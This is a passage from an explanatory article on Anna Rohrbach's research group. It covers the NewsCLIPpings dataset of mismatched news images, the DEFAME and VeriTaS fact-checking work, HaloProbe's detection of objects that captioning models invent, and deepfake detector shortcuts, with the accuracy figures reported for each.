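- They chose the photograph that CLIP rated closest to the caption. For a caption about Angela Merkel and a parliament, this was the governor of Tennessee addressing the state's General Assembly.
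- They chose the photograph whose own caption was most similar. For the same caption, this was a picture of another politician, Ingeborg Berggreen-Merkel, giving a speech.
- They looked for the same person in a different setting, in this case Merkel at a summit.
- They looked for a similar place. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the earthquake and tsunami, they found a road in Chile that an earthquake had destroyed.

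The two stories had to be at least 30 days apart and could not share any names, except when the method looked for the same person. Otherwise the photograph might have fitted the caption. Each caption appears twice in the dataset, once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so the text alone does not reveal which pair is false. An earlier dataset had created false pairs by swapping names in news articles. Luo and her colleagues showed that a model given only the names reached 96 per cent accuracy on one of its tests, compared with 76 per cent for the original system, which used images. They also filtered their own pairs until CLIP, without further training, scored the wrong photograph higher half the time.

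The resulting dataset has about 988,000 pairs, and a smaller set of about 85,000 draws equally on the four methods. On the smaller set, CLIP reached 60.2 per cent accuracy after training on that set and 66.1 per cent after training on all the data. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Matching 400,000 captions took one to two hours on eight graphics processors, so producing such pairs is much easier than detecting them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse the method, but argue that a propagandist would still have to write a caption to suit their purpose.

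Five online workers judged each of 200 pairs without using a search engine and were right 65.6 per cent of the time, about the same as CLIP on those pairs (66.5 per cent). The workers recognised 96.2 per cent of the genuine pairs but only 35.0 per cent of the false ones, perhaps partly because they were asked whether the image "could" belong to the caption. People looking for a deception would probably spot more of the false pairs, but most news readers are not looking for one. The workers were also less accurate when they said a search engine would help (58.9 per cent, against 76.0 per cent otherwise), which suggests that they often lacked the necessary knowledge.

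Later systems supply some of this knowledge. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) gives the detector captions found by searching with the image, and still uses the smaller set for testing. Rohrbach's later work on automated fact-checking also involves looking for outside evidence.

Mismatches made by a program may differ from those made by people. In 2022, Giscard Biamby, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach addressed this with Twitter-COMMs, a collection of more than 884,000 tweets about climate change, COVID-19 and military vehicles. They trained a detector on automatic mismatches and tested it on fakes that people had made to imitate real misinformation. When set to keep false alarms rare, the detector caught 11 per cent more fakes than a strong baseline.

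### Advice in words

*Advisable Learning for Self-Driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020), with Rohrbach as third of five authors, presented the self-driving system that takes advice in ordinary language. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), with Rohrbach as last author, tested GALS, which guides a classifier with a short text, on bird photographs. In the training photographs, the background had always matched the type of bird. GALS was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the next best method on the most difficult combination, usually waterbirds on land. On a gender test based on *Women also Snowboard*, GALS reduced the share of women classified as men from 28.6 to 22.6 per cent. Unlike Equalizer, GALS needs no outlines of people, but it fails when CLIP cannot find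 what the advice refers to.

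## The professorship at TU Darmstadt and the group's research

Rohrbach's chair in Multimodal Grounded Learning is a LOEWE Start Professorship. The state of Hesse offers these posts through its LOEWE programme to attract or keep early-career researchers, and provides up to €2 million over six years for each. According to TU Darmstadt, her professorship is worth about €4.1 million over the six years. LOEWE contributes the full €2 million and the university pays the rest. Marcus Rohrbach's chair belongs to LOEWE's scheme for established researchers and is worth about €4.5 million over five years, including €3 million from LOEWE.

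Both chairs are based at hessian.AI, which does basic research and aims to pass the results on to industry and society. When the university announced the appointments, the centre brought together 22 AI researchers already working in Hesse and was adding 22 new professorships. It also provides computing power, and all five papers described below acknowledge its support.

Anna Rohrbach's group in the Multimodal AI Lab wants to build models that can communicate with people and are "grounded in reality", according to TU Darmstadt's *Multimodal Grounded Learning*. Its topics include image and video description, visual grounding, fact-checking and text-to-image generation. Marcus Rohrbach's group, Multimodal Reliable AI, focuses on making such models dependable. In practice, the groups' work overlaps. Both professors co-wrote the papers on fact-checking and hallucination discussed below, while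 only Anna Rohrbach co-wrote those on deepfakes and image generators.

TU Darmstadt lists the lab's 12 doctoral students together rather than by group. Tobias Braun and Mark Rothermel work on fact-checking, Marcel Klemt and Carlotta Segna on deepfake detection, Reihaneh Zohrabi on hallucination, and Yujin Jeong on compositionality, the way objects, properties and positions combine in a scene. Others study efficient video models, systems built from separate modules, and ways to remove something a trained model has learned. One student works on selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer when its uncertainty is too high.

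Rohrbach received the German Pattern Recognition Award in September 2023, the month the professorship began. The association DAGM gives the award to researchers aged up to 35, with €5,000 donated by Daimler. According to DAGM's *German Pattern Recognition Award*, Rohrbach won for contributions to "Multimodal Learning at the Intersection of Vision and Language". Wieland Brendel also won in 2023, for work on vision models and human perception. The hessian.AI notice *German Pattern Recognition Award 2023 presented to Prof. Anna Rohrbach* is more specific, mentioning unbiased captioning, evaluation measures and datasets for film description. It names no papers, but Equalizer, CHAIR and the film datasets from Saarbrücken fit the description.

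### Fact-checking with DEFAME

In the NewsCLIPpings study, people often lacked the knowledge to tell whether a news photograph belonged to its caption. In *DEFAME* (2024), Braun, Rothermel and colleagues presented a system that looks for such knowledge on the web. It takes a claim, with or without an image, and produces a verdict and a report with links to the evidence. The main version uses GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, without any further training. It works in six steps:

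1. **Plan.** The model reads the claim and chooses among four tools. Web search and image search use queries that the model writes. Reverse image search finds pages containing the same picture, and a geolocation program estimates which country a picture comes from.
2. **Search.** DEFAME runs the chosen tools and downloads up to three pages per search, including their images. It leaves out major fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim, since these could give away the answer.
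3. **Summarise.** The model adds a short summary of each useful result to a running report, together with any relevant images.
4. **Reason.** It compares the claim with the evidence step by step and notes what is missing.
5. **Decide.** It chooses a verdict, such as "supported", "refuted" or "misleading". If it chooses "not enough information", it returns to the first step, for up to three rounds in total.
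6. **Justify.** It writes a short explanation of the verdict for the reader.

One test claim was that a picture showed people dragging Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, into a car after he was shot. GPT-4o on its own rejected the claim for lack of evidence. DEFAME found reports of the shooting by CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera. The geolocation program suggested Poland or the Czech Republic, but the model gave more weight to the news reports and correctly judged the claim supported.

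DEFAME's language model weighs text and images by discussing them in the report, with no formula for how much each piece of evidence counts. DEFAME relies on the search engine and on variety among the results instead of rating the reliability of its sources, so it has little protection if the top results all repeat the same mistake.

The researchers tested DEFAME on three existing collections of claims and a new one, ClaimReview2024+. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

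| Test | Type of claim | Best earlier system | GPT-4o alone | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Text | 65.6 | 62.1 | 70.5 |
| MOCHEG | Text, with text and images as evidence | 48.6 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| VERITE | Image with caption | 58.0 | 78.7 | 83.9 |
| ClaimReview2024+ | Text, some with images | – | 35.2 | 69.7 |

On VERITE, DEFAME beat the best earlier system by 25.9 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone beat that system by 20.7 points. An earlier specialised system did better than DEFAME (82.7 against 78.4 per cent) at telling genuine pairs from those with a swapped image, the task closest to NewsCLIPpings.

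ClaimReview2024+ contains 300 English claims from fact-checks published between November 2023 and January 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. DEFAME was right about these claims almost twice as often as GPT-4o alone, but it gained only 5 to 8 points on the older tests. GPT-4o's training data probably included many of the older claims, along with the fact-checkers' verdicts.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to measure how much each contributed. Without web search, accuracy on ClaimReview2024+ fell from 69.7 to 59.7 per cent. Without reverse image search, accuracy on VERITE fell from 83.9 to 73.7 per cent. Allowing only one round of searching reduced accuracy on MOCHEG from 59.2 to 47.7 per cent, which suggests that many claims needed a follow-up search.

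Among 119 wrong verdicts, the most common problem was confusion between similar categories, such as "refuted" and "misleading". DEFAME also sometimes reached a verdict too early. For example, it accepted a claim after finding a picture that matched the text, without checking that it was the picture in the claim. In several other cases, the test's reference answer was wrong.

DEFAME took about four minutes to check a VERITE claim, at a cost of 13 US cents, while a professional spends about a working day checking a claim and writing the article about it. DEFAME does not match the quality of human fact-checkers, and Braun and colleagues suggest using it as their assistant.

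### Why VeriTaS keeps renewing its claims

ClaimReview2024+ has the same weakness as the older tests, because newer models may have read its claims and verdicts during training. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test that adds 1,000 new claims every quarter. By the first quarter of 2026 it contained 25,000 claims in 54 languages from 104 fact-checking organisations, and many of the claims included images or videos. The team has committed to updating it through at least 2028.

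VeriTaS gives each claim a score between −1 (compromised) and +1 (intact). A claim is intact only if it is true, any picture or video appears in its proper context, and no important context is missing. The system being tested predicts the score, and its error is the square of the difference from the correct score, so confident mistakes count most. If the correct score is +1, answering 0, for "don't know", gives an error of 1, and answering −1 gives an error of 4.

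To measure the effect of training data, the researchers tested models without web access on claims from the whole period. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 for claims made before a model's training data ended to above 0.8 for later ones. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. The error also rose for claims consisting only of text, so the growing number of videos over the same period does not explain the increase. Results on old claims therefore overstate how well a model can check new ones, and usually only the latest quarter is suitable for a fair comparison.

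Renewing the claims this often depends on automation. A program collects published fact-checks, keeps those from recognised organisations and retrieves the original posts. Language models then reword each claim so that it does not reveal the verdict, and four models each convert the fact-checker's conclusion into a score. The program discards the claim if the scores differ too much. A quarter's claims cost about $660 to produce, plus computing time on the lab's own machines.

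Fact-checkers mostly examine false claims, and only about 0.3 per cent of the fact-checks yield an intact one. Language models therefore write corrected versions of false claims to make up half of each quarter's claims. Some of these sound unnatural, which might help a system recognise them, but the team found no noticeable advantage. People also scored 204 claims, and their scores were close to the automatic ones, with an average squared difference of 0.034.

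In the results for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a simple search tool had the lowest error, 0.183, equivalent to one completely wrong answer in 22. DEFAME using the same model had an error of 0.282, and it also did worse than simple search with the two other models tested. With newer models, DEFAME's fixed procedure seems to produce less accurate answers than simple search does. The 2024 study compared DEFAME with GPT-4o without web access, so it could not separate the benefit of DEFAME's six steps from the benefit of searching.

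With Claude, the gap was large for claims with videos (0.411 against 0.210), which the original DEFAME was not designed to handle, and small for claims with images (0.157 against 0.134). DEFAME with Claude had a lower error than simple search on compromised claims (0.123 against 0.202) but a much higher one on intact claims (0.440 against 0.161). With the two other models, DEFAME did worse than simple search on both kinds of claims. Each system ran only once, so the small differences may be due to chance. No system got its error down to 0.1, the level that Rothermel and colleagues consider acceptable.

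### Detecting and removing invented objects with HaloProbe

CHAIR can find invented objects only in captions of photographs that people have already annotated. HaloProbe, which Zohrabi and colleagues presented in 2026, also works on photographs without annotations. It estimates the probability that each object a vision-language model names is really in the photograph.

One possible clue is attention, the values that determine how strongly each part of the image influences the next word. Earlier researchers had reported that models attend more to the image when they name real objects than when they invent them. Zohrabi and colleagues found this difference only when they averaged over whole captions. At most positions in the text, invented objects received at least as much attention as real ones.

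This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arises here because attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and invented objects tend to come late. Suppose that real objects receive an attention of 0.30 early in a caption and 0.10 late, while invented ones receive 0.32 and 0.12. Invented objects receive more attention in both positions. But if 80 per cent of real objects and 20 per cent of invented ones come early, real objects average 0.26 and invented ones 0.16.

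HaloProbe therefore takes into account an object's position and how often the caption mentions it, since captions repeat real objects more often. These clues are so easy to learn that a single network might rely on them and ignore the model's internal signals. The researchers avoided this by training two networks:

- The first estimates a probability f from detailed attention values and the model's confidence in its words. For every combination of position and repetition, its training data contain equal numbers of real and invented objects, so position and repetition alone cannot give the answer.
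- The second estimates a probability g from position and repetition alone, using the natural proportions of real and invented objects.

HaloProbe combines them with Bayes' rule:

p = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

Suppose the internal signals make an object doubtful, with f = 0.3. If the object is mentioned early in the caption and g is 0.9, then p = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, and HaloProbe accepts it. If it is mentioned late and g is 0.6, then p = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39, and HaloProbe treats it as invented.

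For the older model LLaVA-1.5, HaloProbe classified 90.0 per cent of objects correctly, but calling every object real would be right in over 84 per cent of cases. On a more informative measure, the area under the ROC curve, HaloProbe reached 0.935, compared with 0.902 for the best earlier method. On deliberately unusual cases, with invented objects early in the caption and real ones late, its accuracy was only 62.3 per cent. A single network trained in the ordinary way reached 52.7 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

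The researchers used the estimates to reduce hallucination in two ways. In guided generation, the vision-language model writes five possible continuations of up to 20 tokens each. HaloProbe keeps the one with the fewest invented objects, with a small bonus for real ones, and the process repeats until the caption is complete. In the other method, HaloProbe marks the suspected objects in a finished caption and OpenAI's GPT-5 edits them out. The table shows the percentage of captions with at least one invented object (CHAIRₛ) for each method and for the ordinary way of generating text it was compared with.

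| Model | Ordinary caption | After editing | Ordinary beam search | Guided generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 | 17.6 | 52.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8 | 12.2 | 25.8 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6 | 16.6 | 34.6 | 15.0 |

F1, a score that also falls when a caption omits objects in the image, stayed the same or rose slightly in all six comparisons, so the captions did not improve simply by naming fewer objects.

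Several rival methods change the attention values while the model generates text. The best reduced LLaVA-1.5's rate to 25.0 per cent, but such changes can damage the text. In one example, a description of a pan of rice and broccoli turned into "rice pilaf" repeated endlessly. HaloProbe only reads the attention values, so the model generates text as usual.

The computing power needed for guided generation grows in proportion to the number of continuations, and editing requires a second, powerful model. Zohrabi and colleagues give no running times. Both methods also need access to the model's internal values, which companies rarely provide for their closed models. Editing can also remove correct information, since HaloProbe wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the real objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions.

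Another limitation is that HaloProbe was trained on labels from CHAIR, the same metric used to evaluate it. Hsu and colleagues criticised CHAIR for counting harmless mentions, such as "no cars are visible", so some of the improvement for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 may come from removing these.

### Deepfakes and image generators

*DeepFake Doctor* (2025) by Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach also examines shortcuts in the data. In a widely used collection of deepfake videos, the fake soundtracks begin with a short silence, and one version of the researchers' detector relied on it. When they cut the silence, the detector's area under the ROC curve on genuine videos with fake sound fell from almost 1 to 0.54. Starting the training clips at random points largely solved the problem. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025), Jeong, Uselis and colleagues tested whether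 image generators can also be used to match captions to pictures. They added noise to a picture, had the generator predict the noise once for each possible caption, and chose the caption that gave the smallest error. Generators did well on pictures they had made themselves but much worse on those from other generators. The newest one tested, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, lost up to 38 percentage points on pictures of two objects.

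### Public statements since 2023

In a first-person profile for hessian.AI, Rohrbach says she is interested in explainable models, "diagnosing and addressing bias" and models that can learn from advice given in words. A limited web search found no interview, talk or individually signed statement since 2023 in which she discusses trust in AI, misinformation, AI risk or regulation.

She has, however, made statements jointly with co-authors. In the DEFAME paper, she and her three co-authors call automated fact-checking inevitable given the amount of disinformation, but write that their results do not yet justify using the system in the real world. They warn that governments or platforms could misuse such systems to suppress dissent or critical journalism, and they want users to be able to challenge automated decisions and humans to retain oversight. Klemt and colleagues recommend caution with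 their deepfake detectors because the training data may contain biases. Neither text indicates which points came from Rohrbach.
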